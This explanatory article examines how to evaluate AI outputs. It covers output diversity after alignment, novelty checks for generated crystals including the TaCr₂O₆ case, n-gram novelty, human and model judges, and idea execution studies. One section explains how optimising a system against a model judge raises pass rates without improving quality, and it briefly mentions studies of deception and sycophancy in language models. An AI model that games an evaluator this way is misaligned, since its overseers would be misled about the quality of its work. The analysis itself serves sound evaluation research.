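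They then added one metaphor for each topic to the training examples and took 100 samples per topic. If the added metaphor used the model's most common image, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the new outputs. If it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in 1% to 12%. Food images failed entirely when added only once. After one training example called time a sandwich, the model still used a river most often, in 48% of its metaphors for time. The food image for time took hold only when the example appeared five to seven times.

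Base models also showed these habits without further training. Given a phrase announcing a metaphor and then "time is", Llama 3.1 produced a wide range of images, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same text, 87% of its metaphors described time as a river. With the same opening, OLMo 3 called time a thief in 85% of cases and Qwen3 did so in 76%. Metaphors for hope varied more, with each model's most common image appearing in about a third of its outputs.

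The experiments make a good case that alignment can bring out preferences a model already has. But alignment could still be partly responsible for the lack of variety. The same base model gave varied answers until a phrase typical of a chat assistant was placed before them, and alignment makes a model behave like an assistant all the time. Pre-training text may also contain conversations with earlier chatbots, so a base model could have picked up their clichés. Fortier and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge. They tested only one task and five topics, with far fewer training examples than companies use.

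### What counts as a different answer

Liu found almost no loss of variety in Tulu 3 8B, while Fortier and colleagues found strong convergence in the same model. Differences in how the studies measured variety explain much of this disagreement. If a model writes ten lighthouse stories with the same plot in different words, grouping them by the text characters they share could give ten groups, whereas a measure of meaning would show them to be much alike. The prompts also differed, as Liu used short factual questions and Fortier and colleagues used open-ended requests with long answers.

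A measure of meaning has the opposite weakness, because it can rate ten stories with different plots as similar when they share a lighthouse, a keeper and the sea. Jain and colleagues therefore count functional diversity, the number of responses that a user would find meaningfully different, using a taxonomy that states which differences matter for each type of request. In preliminary experiments, they found that functional diversity does not necessarily collapse during alignment.

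Their test with human annotators gives some support to this way of counting. When language models judged the same pairs of responses using the taxonomy's definitions, their judgments correlated with the majority human verdict at 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embeddings and 0.63 for vocabulary. For creative writing alone, though, embeddings reached 0.79 and the three language models ranged from 0.67 to 0.87, so the taxonomy's advantage there is unclear. The human annotators also agreed least on creative writing.

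A good general measure of diversity can still miss the difference that matters to a particular person. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) argues that diversity has meaning only relative to a stated context. When he asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for love stories about a nurse, it usually wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. Even if the plots varied a great deal, a reader who cared about the characters would have found the stories alike.

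Quality also affects the comparison. If a base model gives nine different stories and only three suit a child, it offers the parent less than a tuned model that gives five different stories, all suitable. Fortier and colleagues cite work by Shypula and others in which preference-tuned models could outperform base models when the measure accounted for quality. Liu's counts of distinct groups do not separate good answers from bad ones.

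The evidence doesn't support a general rule that alignment destroys useful variety. Alignment makes the repetition worse in some models, but Tulu 3's results on factual questions show that it doesn't have to do so by every measure. The studies are a poor guide to the newest systems, because they mostly tested small models or models from 2025 and earlier.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

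Changing how a program draws tokens helps only a little. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which drops unlikely tokens using a threshold that adapts to the model's confidence, allowing a much higher temperature. Extreme repetition became less common, but 81% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61% were above 0.8. Liu tried three other sampling settings on Qwen3-14B, and none reduced the share of questions whose answers all fell into a single group. Sampling methods can correct the distortion that masking introduces, but here the model's own probabilities are narrowly concentrated.

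Prompting has done better at restoring diversity. Liu cites verbalized sampling, which recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity without retraining. Jain and colleagues also tried their task-specific prompts on metaphors about time. They plotted the responses as points on a plane and measured the area they covered. Compared with ordinary sampling, the prompts increased this area by a factor of 3.5 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 1.7 for GPT-4o and 1.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

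Changes to training are less well tested. Adding more varied examples to instruction tuning may not be enough, since the model in Fortier and colleagues' experiment returned to the river so consistently. Jain and colleagues had some early success with reinforcement learning that rewards both quality and functional diversity. Their method also let them discourage variety on requests with one right answer.

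A remedy for low diversity is useful only if the extra outputs are still acceptable. Jain and colleagues found a large trade-off between diversity and quality for GPT-4o when they measured diversity by vocabulary and quality with a general reward model. The trade-off almost disappeared when they counted functional differences instead and graded each response against a checklist written for its prompt. It was more noticeable for open-weight models, perhaps because they more often misclassified the type of request.

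## How can one check that an output is new?

Whether an output counts as new depends on the chosen collection of earlier work, measure of similarity and threshold. A parent who checks stories only against the books at home will call more of them new than one who searches a library. Comparing plots will turn up more matches than comparing sentences.

Researchers who design crystals have written these choices into a specification. They measure the share of a model's outputs that are stable, unique and novel (S.U.N.), and they can search large databases of known crystals. Crystals are therefore a good case for seeing how a novelty check works and where it fails.

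### Stable, unique and novel

A crystal is an arrangement of atoms that repeats in every direction, so a description of one repeating block, the unit cell, describes the whole. MatterGen, a diffusion model from Microsoft, starts with a random cell and gradually adjusts its shape, its elements and the positions of its atoms. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025), in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, trained it on 607,683 structures and judged its output by three tests:

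- Stable: the crystal's energy is at most 0.1 electronvolts (eV) per atom above the convex hull. The hull is the lowest energy that known materials, alone or mixed, can reach with the same overall proportions of elements.
- Unique: the crystal matches no other crystal from the same generator.
- Novel: the crystal matches nothing in a reference collection of 850,384 ordered structures and 117,652 disordered ones. In an ordered crystal each position holds one definite element, while in a disordered crystal several elements share a position at random.

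Suppose, for example, that the elements A and B each have an energy of zero, and their only known compound, AB, has an energy of −1.0 eV per atom. A mixture of A and AB with three atoms of A for each atom of B has an energy of −0.5 eV per atom. A proposed crystal A₃B with an energy of −0.45 eV per atom is 0.05 above the hull. It could release a little energy by splitting into A and AB, but it passes the test. At −0.35 it would be 0.15 above the hull and would fail.

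The threshold is above zero because chemists often make materials slightly above the hull. Zeni and colleagues calculated the energies of 1,024 MatterGen crystals, and 75% passed at 0.1 eV per atom, but only 3% would have passed at zero. In the *Peer Review File* that Nature published with the paper, a referee objected that the results depended so heavily on the threshold. The team replied that a limit of zero would have excluded the one crystal they managed to make, which was 0.024 eV above the hull.

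To test whether crystals are new and unique, a program tries to overlay one crystal on another, allowing small differences. By this measure, 61% of MatterGen's crystals were new. All of the first 1,000 were unique, but only 52% were unique once it had generated ten million, so a uniqueness score means little without the number of outputs.

### What passes the filters

*LEMAT-GENBENCH* (Betala, Gleason and colleagues, 2025) applied the tests in sequence to 12 models, taking 2,500 crystals from all but one. The software first discards outputs that are malformed or physically implausible, such as crystals with atoms almost on top of each other. It then removes repeats and known structures, and checks the stability of what remains. The scores are percentages of all outputs, so a model that produces a few good crystals among thousands of broken ones scores low.

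The team reserved "stable" for crystals on or below the hull and called those up to 0.1 eV above it metastable. They estimated energies with machine-learning models, which are faster than the quantum calculations behind MatterGen's published results. They also put crystals from other sources through the same filters for comparison:

| Source of crystals | Unique | Novel | Stable, unique and novel | Metastable, unique and novel |
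|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatterGen | 95.1% | 70.5% | 0.1% | 15.8% |
| PLaID++, a language model trained to favour stability | 77.8% | 24.2% | 0.9% | 7.8% |
| Random elements in known crystal patterns | 97.0% | 94.5% | 0.1% | 14.1% |
| Swapping elements in known stable compounds | 91.6% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Entries from AFLOW, an existing database | 87.1% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

No model scored above 0.9% on the strict version of S.U.N. On the looser version, MatterGen scored highest of the models, but placing elements at random came close. The comparison favors the random method, because the researchers had already discarded any of its candidates that looked too unstable. Even so, it shows that a high novelty score proves little by itself, since random combinations are nearly always new.

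The last row shows that an incomplete reference collection can make known crystals look new. Those crystals came from a database, yet the check classified more than a fifth of them as new because the reference collection of about five million structures does not draw on that database directly. A smaller collection makes the error worse. When Betala and colleagues used MP-20 as the reference, the much smaller dataset on which all 12 models had trained, MatterGen's measured novelty rose from 70.5% to 83.1%.

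The collection also affects which crystals count as stable, because known materials define the hull. Adding a known form of A₃B with an energy of −0.6 to the earlier example would put the proposed crystal, at −0.45, 0.15 above the hull, so it would fail. For PLaID++, the share of strictly stable crystals was 27.2% with the small collection and 6.4% with the large one.

### The case of TaCr₂O₆

Zeni and colleagues wanted to show that a laboratory could make one of MatterGen's designs. They used MatterGen to generate 8,192 candidate crystals for each of four target values of bulk modulus, which measures resistance to compression. Filters for novelty, uniqueness, stability and the presence of oxygen left 75 candidates. Experts chose four of these, and the laboratory made one, the tantalum chromium oxide TaCr₂O₆.

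On the Microsoft web page that announced MatterGen, the researchers called TaCr₂O₆ "a novel material". The target for this crystal was a bulk modulus of 200 gigapascals (GPa). Four measurements averaged 158 GPa, and the team took the highest, 169 GPa, as the best estimate because the powder sample was probably not fully compact.

One of the three failed candidates, Cr₂MoO₆, was not new. A referee pointed out in the *Peer Review File* that chemists had reported making it in 1978, at high temperature and pressure. The compound had passed the novelty check because the reference collection did not include it.

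TaCr₂O₆ raised a different problem. MatterGen's design assigned each metal position to either tantalum or chromium, but in the sample the two metals shared the positions at random. The usual energy calculations can't handle shared positions, so researchers represent a disordered material by ordered examples with roughly the right proportions. One disordered material can have many such examples, and a simple matching program may count each as a separate material.

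An early version of *MatterGen* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2023) counted any crystal as novel if it was absent from the reference data. A referee called that definition "certainly not enough", citing criticism by Leeman and colleagues of another project's claims to have made new materials. The team then wrote a matcher that looks for elements similar enough to replace each other, blends them and compares the results. They also added disordered structures to the reference data. MatterGen's novelty rate fell from 68% to 61%, and in one search for magnets the number of stable, unique and novel candidates fell from 248 to 59, though TaCr₂O₆ still counted as novel.

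Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that it should not have. The sample, he says, is essentially a compound that chemists first reported in 1971, in which tantalum and chromium share the metal positions equally. That compound was in MatterGen's reference collection. (His title places it in the training data, but the training data held only ordered versions of it, three of which he shows.)

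The published descriptions of the two crystals look different because they use different orientations. After a 90-degree rotation, the structures match. The edges of their unit cells differ by at most 0.6%, and the oxygen atoms are in the same positions within measurement uncertainty.

The program probably missed the match because the proportions of the metals differed. It compared a design with a disordered entry only if the share of each element agreed to within 10%. Tantalum fills a third of the metal positions in TaCr₂O₆ but half of them in the 1971 compound. The design was also ordered, which made its unit cell three times as long as the sample's.

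Juelsholt then questioned whether the laboratory had made TaCr₂O₆. He reanalysed the team's X-ray data and estimated that tantalum filled 43% of the metal positions, which is closer to the one-half in the old compound than to the one-third in the design. The team's analysis had treated the atoms as still, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated proportions. His model fits the data better, but he warns that his figure could also be wrong because the paper did not describe the instrument in enough detail. He suggests measuring the sample again.

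Even if the proportions were exactly as designed, whether the material would be new is debatable. Oxides of tantalum and chromium keep the same basic structure from no tantalum up to about 65%, so a chemist could announce any number of "new" compounds by changing the proportions slightly. Juelsholt thinks a new point in such a series matters only if nobody had considered that combination or range before, or if the exact proportions give the material better properties. He thinks TaCr₂O₆ meets neither condition. The series was well known, and the 1971 compound has a bulk modulus of 181 GPa, higher than the 169 GPa measured for the sample and closer to the target.

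The developers had already given some of these warnings. They reported that the sample was disordered, noted that some structures they counted as unique might be alloys of the same elements in different proportions, and described their matcher as "an initial solution". Juelsholt did not contact them before publishing, so his paper does not include their answer. He also looked through MatterGen's other published designs, and the only known compounds he found were some iron-based oxides that the developers had already identified as probably disordered.

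His evidence that the structure was already known is strong, but the exact composition of the sample remains uncertain. The case also shows that whether a material counts as new can depend on the choice of threshold. A matcher that ignored proportions would have found the match with the 1971 compound, but it would also have rejected any material that was valuable because it mixed familiar elements in better proportions.

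### A stricter test and its control

A crystal can be absent from every database and still be an obvious variation on a known one. Negishi and Walsh (2026), in *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials*, tested for this by trying to rebuild generated crystals from the training data. They took 10,000 crystals from each of five models and kept those that were chemically plausible and within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull. Their program then did the following for each crystal:

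1. Compare it with every training crystal. If one matches, the generated crystal is a duplicate.
2. If none matches, look for training crystals with a similar structure, whatever their elements. Keep up to six whose elements are chemically closest to those of the generated crystal.
3. Swap in the generated crystal's elements and let the atoms settle into a nearby low-energy arrangement.
4. If the result matches the generated crystal, count that crystal as substituted. Otherwise, count it as unmatched.

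They ran the same procedure on a control group of known materials, which came from the same dataset but had been kept out of the training data.

| Source of crystals | Duplicate | Substituted | Unmatched | Duplicate or substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatterGen | 20.5% | 60.6% | 18.9% | 81.1% |
| DiffCSP++ | 28.7% | 63.0% | 8.3% | 91.7% |
| WyckoffTransformer | 26.6% | 59.7% | 13.7% | 86.3% |
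| Crystalite | 29.6% | 60.5% | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Chemeleon2 | 8.3% | 80.3% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| Known materials held out of training | 5.4% | 88.4% | 6.2% | 93.8% |

Between 81% and 92% of the plausible crystals were copies of training crystals or could be obtained from one by swapping elements. The crystals with swapped elements would have passed an ordinary novelty check.

The last row makes this result much weaker evidence against the models. Of the known materials absent from the models' training data, 93.8% fell into the same two classes, a higher share than for any model's output. Chemists have often found new compounds by replacing elements in known structures, so a specification that accepted only unmatched crystals would reject most real discoveries along with the models' routine variations.

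Four of the five models copied training crystals between 20% and 30% of the time, far more often than in the control, where only 5.4% of the held-out materials matched one. Some of that 5.4% may come from loose matching tolerances. By default, the matching program allows the edges of two unit cells to differ by up to 20% and their angles by up to 5 degrees. When Negishi and Walsh halved all the tolerances, the figure for the held-out materials fell only to 4.2%, so most of these matches were close.

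Chemeleon2's developers trained it against a novelty test, using reinforcement learning to steer it away from duplicates. It produced far fewer duplicates than the other models, but its share of unmatched crystals was only 11.4%, lower than MatterGen's. The training seems to have replaced exact copies mainly with crystals that an element swap could produce.

The models' output was least novel for highly symmetrical crystals. All of MatterGen's cubic crystals, the most symmetrical kind, matched known patterns, although many other cubic patterns were possible. Negishi and Walsh listed the possible patterns with up to 20 atoms in the smallest repeating unit, and the training data contained less than 5% of the cubic ones. The models copied more often where training examples were sparse, and could combine familiar local arrangements into unfamiliar larger ones where examples were plentiful.

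An unmatched crystal isn't necessarily original. One unmatched crystal from MatterGen was a training crystal with a nickel atom removed, and another was two training crystals stacked together. Older search programs already make changes of this kind. Allowing more kinds of change when matching would leave fewer crystals unmatched, but the held-out materials would have to be matched under the same rules for a fair comparison. The study measured only what the models can reach, so a model that finds useful substitutions faster than older methods could still be worth having.

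### Counting unseen word sequences

For text, a common check is to count word sequences that do not appear in earlier work. Choose a length n and a collection C. The novelty of a text is then

(number of n-word sequences in the text that are absent from C) / (number of n-word sequences in the text).

Suppose C contains only the sentence "The keeper climbed the stairs and lit the lamp." It has nine words and therefore six four-word sequences. If a system writes "steps" instead of "stairs", four of the six sequences change, and the score is 67%. If it writes "ghost" instead of "keeper", only two change, because the word is near the start, and the score is 33%. The synonym scores twice as high as the word that changes the story.

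Sequence length matters just as much. Either change scores 25% with two-word sequences but 100% with nine-word sequences, because the whole sentence is then a single sequence that C does not contain. Two studies that use different lengths can therefore give very different figures for the same story.

The formula measures new wording. A story that retells a published plot in fresh words can score close to 100%, and so can a translation if the collection has no text in the new language. Words drawn at random from a dictionary would also score very high, much as random elements did in the crystal benchmark. But a startling idea put in plain, familiar phrases may score low.

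This makes the count a doubtful substitute for a reader's judgment of originality. When Jain and colleagues asked people whether two responses differed meaningfully, a vocabulary-based measure matched their answers less well than embeddings did. They compared the responses with each other, not with earlier literature, so the result is only indirect evidence about originality. But a measure that often misses differences that readers see between two new stories will probably also miss them when one of the stories is old.

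The count is more useful for detecting copying. Apart from quotations and stock text, two writers are unlikely to produce the same run of thirty words by chance. A publisher could therefore set a hard constraint that no story shares a run of that length with any text in a stated collection. A program can enforce this exactly, but only for those texts. Companies rarely reveal their training data, so an outsider may be unable to search the texts that a model is most likely to have copied. The search also covers only finished stories, so it can't guarantee that later ones will be free of memorised passages.

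A rule against shared wording would not stop a system from retelling the same story about a storm and a rescued fisherman. To catch that, someone would have to compare plots and decide how similar two can be before the second no longer counts as new.

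## How can value be checked when it rests on judgement or shows only later?

A program can compare a new story with old ones, but only readers can decide whether it is any good, and readers differ. One parent may find a lighthouse story touching and another sentimental, though both know children's books well. An expert can read a proposal for an experiment in minutes, but much of its value depends on the result, which may take months to get. Asking more experts helps when their opinions vary at random, but much less when they all share the same mistaken forecast.

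### What a panel of experts measures

Psychologists who study creativity often ask several people to rate a work and then average their ratings. Teresa Amabile described the best-known procedure, the consensual assessment technique, in 1982. *DesignTaste* (2026) summarises it as relying on independent judgements by people who know the field. For children's stories, the panel might be librarians and editors. Each rates the stories alone, usually without being given a definition of creativity, and the researchers then check whether the ratings agree well enough to average.

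The simplest measure of agreement is the share of identical verdicts, but chance alone can make this share high. Suppose two librarians each call 80% of the stories creative and give the same verdict on 76% of them. If they had assigned verdicts at random at the same rate, they would have agreed on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by its maximum possible value, which gives (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25.

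Ratings on a scale need other statistics. If one librarian rates three stories 1, 2 and 3 and another rates them 3, 4 and 5, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation is a perfect 1, because it is unaffected by the two-point difference between them. The intraclass correlation, in the version that measures absolute agreement, is only 0.33. A specification that sets a pass mark needs absolute agreement, but agreement on the order is enough for picking the best story of ten.

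An average is steadier than the opinions that go into it. If the ratings of any two judges correlate at r, the average of k judges has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where reliability is the correlation to expect with the averages of another panel of the same size. With r = 0.3, two judges reach 0.46 and ten reach 0.81. A panel of ten can therefore give nearly repeatable averages even though its members often disagree.

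That makes it easy to mistake a stable average for agreement. Suppose all ten librarians give one story a 3, while another gets a 5 from half of them and a 1 from the rest. Both average 3. An app that reads to children unsupervised should probably avoid the second story, but a magazine that wants memorable fiction should probably prefer it.

Some tests of taste leave out divisive works. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) accepts a comparison between two works only if at least three experts have judged it and their agreement is at least 60%. This gives cleaner labels, but a high score is then only weak evidence that a judge can handle work that divides experts.

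The alternative is to predict each expert's verdicts separately, as Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did in *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*. They used 48 stories, each with yes-or-no verdicts from three experts on five questions about originality and flexibility. When GPT-5 was given one example of an expert's earlier verdicts, its predictions correlated at 0.24 with the individual verdicts. Much smaller models that the team trained reached 0.52 to 0.61. The gain is hard to interpret because the method's central score uses the expert's written explanation of the verdict it predicts.

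### Language models as readers

Panels are slow and expensive, so developers often ask a language model to do the rating. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) tested how well this works for short stories. The study used 100 stories that people had posted on a Reddit writing forum and 100 by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrote 20 each. A mixed group of 115 volunteers rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities. The model judge, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, rated each quality in a separate session so one score could not influence the next. Neither the volunteers nor the judge knew which stories came from people.

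The volunteers' ratings of the two groups of stories differed significantly on only two qualities, authenticity and elaboration, and the AI stories scored higher on both. The model judge rated the AI stories higher on all eleven qualities and gave every AI story the top mark on six of them, including originality and creativity.

The team then compared the two sets of ratings for the human-written stories using Kendall's rank correlation. This is the share of story pairs ranked in the same order in both sets, minus the share ranked in opposite orders, adjusted for ties.

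| Quality | Volunteers' average: human stories, AI stories | Model's average: human stories, AI stories | Rank correlation, human stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 3.20, 3.07 | 4.77, 4.90 | 0.01 |
| Creativity | 3.16, 3.27 | 4.90, 5.00 | 0.23 |
| Elaboration | 3.17, 3.54 | 4.86, 5.00 | 0.31 |

Without ties, a correlation of 0.23 would mean that both sides ordered about 62% of pairs the same way, and 0.01 would mean they agreed about as often as expected by chance. Elaboration, which depends on visible features such as detail, had the highest correlation of the eleven qualities. It also correlated most closely with the model's creativity scores, whereas the volunteers' creativity scores correlated mainly with novelty, originality, surprise and value.

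Some of the mismatch may come from noise in the volunteers' ratings. Each story had only 2.2 ratings on average, and Tutone and colleagues give no figure for how well the volunteers agreed. If their ratings correlated at 0.3, even a judge whose scores matched the average opinion of all possible readers would have a Pearson correlation of only about √0.46 = 0.68 with the average of two ratings. But such noise cannot explain why the judge gave so many stories full marks. The study also tested only one judge, and newer models may do better.

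### Why other studies found closer agreement

Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh (2025), in *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation*, reported what they call strong agreement between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and human annotators. Two annotators rated 100 short literary texts by Persian speakers and 100 by GPT-3.5 on originality, fluency, flexibility and elaboration. Intraclass correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.78 between the two annotators, and from 0.39 to 0.69 between Claude and the annotators' average.

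The texts were much easier to judge than the Reddit-style stories, since most were about a sentence long and the stories ran to hundreds of words. A sentence has no plot that could take an unexpected turn. The annotators also answered twelve fairly concrete questions, such as whether the grammar was correct and whether the sentence contained a simile, metaphor, antithesis or hyperbole. They had met beforehand to agree on standards, which the 115 volunteers had not. Such meetings reduce noise, but they can also remove differences in taste between judges.

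The studies also use different correlation statistics. Kendall's usually gives lower values than the others for the same data. With bell-shaped ratings, a Kendall correlation of 0.23 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.35. This conversion narrows the gap with the Persian study, but the result for surprise remains practically zero.

The choice of model mattered even with everything else held constant. For the fluency of the human-written Persian texts, Claude's scores had a correlation of 0.39 with the annotators' scores, while GPT-4o's had a correlation of −0.26. GPT-4o also tended to score the machine-written texts higher. Tourajmehr and colleagues chose Claude as their judge after seeing these results, so Claude's figures may slightly overstate its agreement with the annotators.

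*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checks its model judges with the alternative annotator test, which suits subjective work better than a fixed correlation does. Trained researchers or experts rated output for tasks ranging from story writing to unusual uses for a bottle. The test leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the model matches the remaining ones about as well as the missing person did. A model that passes can replace one annotator on that task. The paper reports that its judges came much closer to human ratings than earlier automatic measures had. The test can't establish that the annotators were right, and that limit matters most when the work's value will show only later.

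### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, measured how much expert ratings of research ideas change once the ideas are carried out. They built on their earlier study, in which reviewers had rated ideas from a program running the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet higher than ideas from human researchers. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, on topics such as bias, coding and factual accuracy, and each was meant to take no more than three months to carry out.

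In the new study, 43 researchers each named their preferred topics and received a random idea from those topics, without being told its source. Nineteen ideas came from people and 24 from the model. The researchers could change details of the experiments, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. They each spent an average of 103 hours and submitted their code and a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know the source of the ideas, wrote 181 reviews. The table gives the average scores out of ten.

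| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas lost between 1.0 and 2.0 points. Human ideas lost 0.6 points on the overall score and hardly changed on the other measures. The model's ideas fell further on all four measures, and each difference was statistically significant. Stricter reviewing in the second round can't explain this, because both groups of ideas went through the same two rounds.

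The experiment shows that the model's lead disappeared. It is less clear that the human ideas ended up better. They scored significantly higher on everything except novelty when each review was counted as separate evidence, but reviews of the same project are not independent. With one average score per project, none of the differences was significant.

Reviewers of the original proposals often assumed the method would work. Reviewers of the finished papers could see the results, and also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Some of the model's plans were also unrealistic. Six of its ideas called for human evaluation, for instance by native speakers of several languages, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out these six ideas did not change the conclusions.

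Even within each group, the overall scores before and after execution hardly correlated, at 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for the model's. For excitement about the model's ideas the correlation was −0.32, so the ideas that reviewers found more exciting at first tended to score lower after execution. With so few ideas these figures are rough, and a moderate correlation could still exist. But the first scores would have been little help in deciding which of these projects to fund.

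These results describe a model from 2024 and one kind of research. Later AI agents have had some success with ideas that they could test. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), AI agents proposed and tested training methods against ten measurable faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. In *TasteVal* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments on eight AI research tasks and used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. Neither study repeats the 2025 experiment, in which the model had to make its forecast before anyone had seen a result. But both suggest that a system can make up for poor forecasts by testing its ideas, if testing takes few resources.

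### Judging proposals before anyone runs them

When a trial is expensive, researchers need a substitute for its outcome. *TastyBench*, a 2025 test, used how quickly papers gathered citations. Leading models at the time were bad at predicting this from summaries, but the test's developers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of value.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used expert preference instead. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals, with four scoring each one, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time.

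Discussion alone did not raise that figure. After revision, agreement with researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion was 49%. It reached 68% only for judgements that researchers reported making with strong confidence, which were fewer than one in five. The team built the test from these judgements and required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs of proposals. Other researchers agreed with the chosen answers an estimated 77% of the time, though this estimate often combines scores from two different people. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement.

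Recordings of the discussions show why the experts differed. In 17% of disagreements, an expert had misread the proposal. In 23%, the two expected different results, for example about how widely a technique would work, and running the experiment could have settled the disagreement. In another 21%, they gave different weights to importance, novelty and practicality, which no experiment can settle.

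The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time. The other models scored from about 41% upwards, all within the range that guessing could produce. Each proposal answered a question, and the researchers and models had the same instructions not to focus on how well it did so, but the models still gave the question too much weight. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. Removing the question raised the models' scores on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of two proposals could also shift a model's stated preference by up to 25 points.

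Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on this task, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. Since a model's score on 92 pairs is uncertain by about ten points either way, small differences between models mean little.

The experts gave quick opinions. They had 90 minutes for fifteen proposals before the discussions, or six minutes each, and a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that this was long enough to form a considered view. Nobody has carried out the proposals, so the test measures how well a model predicts experienced researchers' preferences. The 2025 experiment gives reason to doubt that such preferences predict results.

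### Putting a rating into a specification

A rating can still serve as a soft constraint, provided that the tester knows how often it is wrong. Suppose the requirement is that a panel of librarians would accept at least 95% of a system's stories, and a language model does the daily checking. Let s be the share of acceptable stories that the model passes, and f the share of unacceptable ones that it passes by mistake. If a share a of all the stories is acceptable, the model's pass rate is

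q = a·s + (1 − a)·f, and therefore a = (q − f) / (s − f).

If the librarians check a sample and find s = 0.95 and f = 0.20, a pass rate of 87.5% means 90% of the stories are acceptable, so the system fails the requirement. The formula cannot be used if s and f are equal. That would have happened with the judge in the study by Tutone and colleagues, which gave every AI story full marks for creativity, so all of them, good or bad, would have passed at any pass mark.

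Suppose the developer trains the system to pass the model's check more often. The share of acceptable stories stays at 90%, but the bad ones become more like the ones the model passes, and f rises from 0.20 to 0.80. The pass rate rises to 93.5%. A tester who still uses the old error rates will calculate that 98% of the stories are acceptable and conclude that the system meets the requirement, although it is no closer to doing so than before. The model that checks the stories hasn't changed, but the librarians measured its error rates on the earlier stories, and those rates don't hold for the new ones.

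Choosing the highest-rated outputs has a similar effect without training. If ratings correlate with real value at 0.3 and both follow bell curves, stories rated two standard deviations above the mean will average only 0.6 standard deviations above the mean in value. Tutone and colleagues warn that training on such ratings could make models' writing more uniform. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

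The remedy is to measure the error rates again, with fresh human ratings of the trained system's own output. For stories, this takes some reading time. For research ideas, it means carrying out a sample of them, including some that the judge rejected, to find out how many good ideas it wrongly rejects. At 103 hours per idea, carrying out 40 would take more than 4,000 hours.

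## When can a mechanical checker guarantee a new result?

Ratings and trials are slow because nobody can tell immediately whether a story is good or an experiment will work. A claimed solution to an equation is easier to judge, since anyone can put in the numbers and see whether the two sides are equal. Where such a test exists, an unreliable generator can be part of a reliable system. The generator proposes candidates, a mechanical checker tests each one, and the system outputs only those that pass.

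A mechanical checker can guarantee a new result if it is sound, meaning it accepts only acceptable outputs. A system with a sound checker never releases a bad output, however often the generator is wrong. As in rejection sampling, failures only take time, so a developer can let the generator guess wildly. If the checker also rejects some good candidates, the search takes longer, but the guarantee still holds.

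Small flaws in the checker matter more as the problem gets harder. Suppose one candidate in a million solves a hard problem, and the checker mistakenly accepts one wrong candidate in ten thousand. Out of a million candidates, the system will release about one real solution and a hundred false ones. If half the candidates were right, the same checker would accept only one false solution for every ten thousand real ones.

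### A counterexample that anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or shrinks space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first, so no two inputs share an output. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions. He had found it with the company's model Fable 5, as Monash Lens reported in *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*.

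The mathematician Terence Tao explained the counterexample on his blog What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). With x, y and z for the three inputs, the map's outputs are:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). The map therefore has no inverse, because an inverse would have to send one point back to three. Checking this takes a few minutes. For example, the third output for the second point is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

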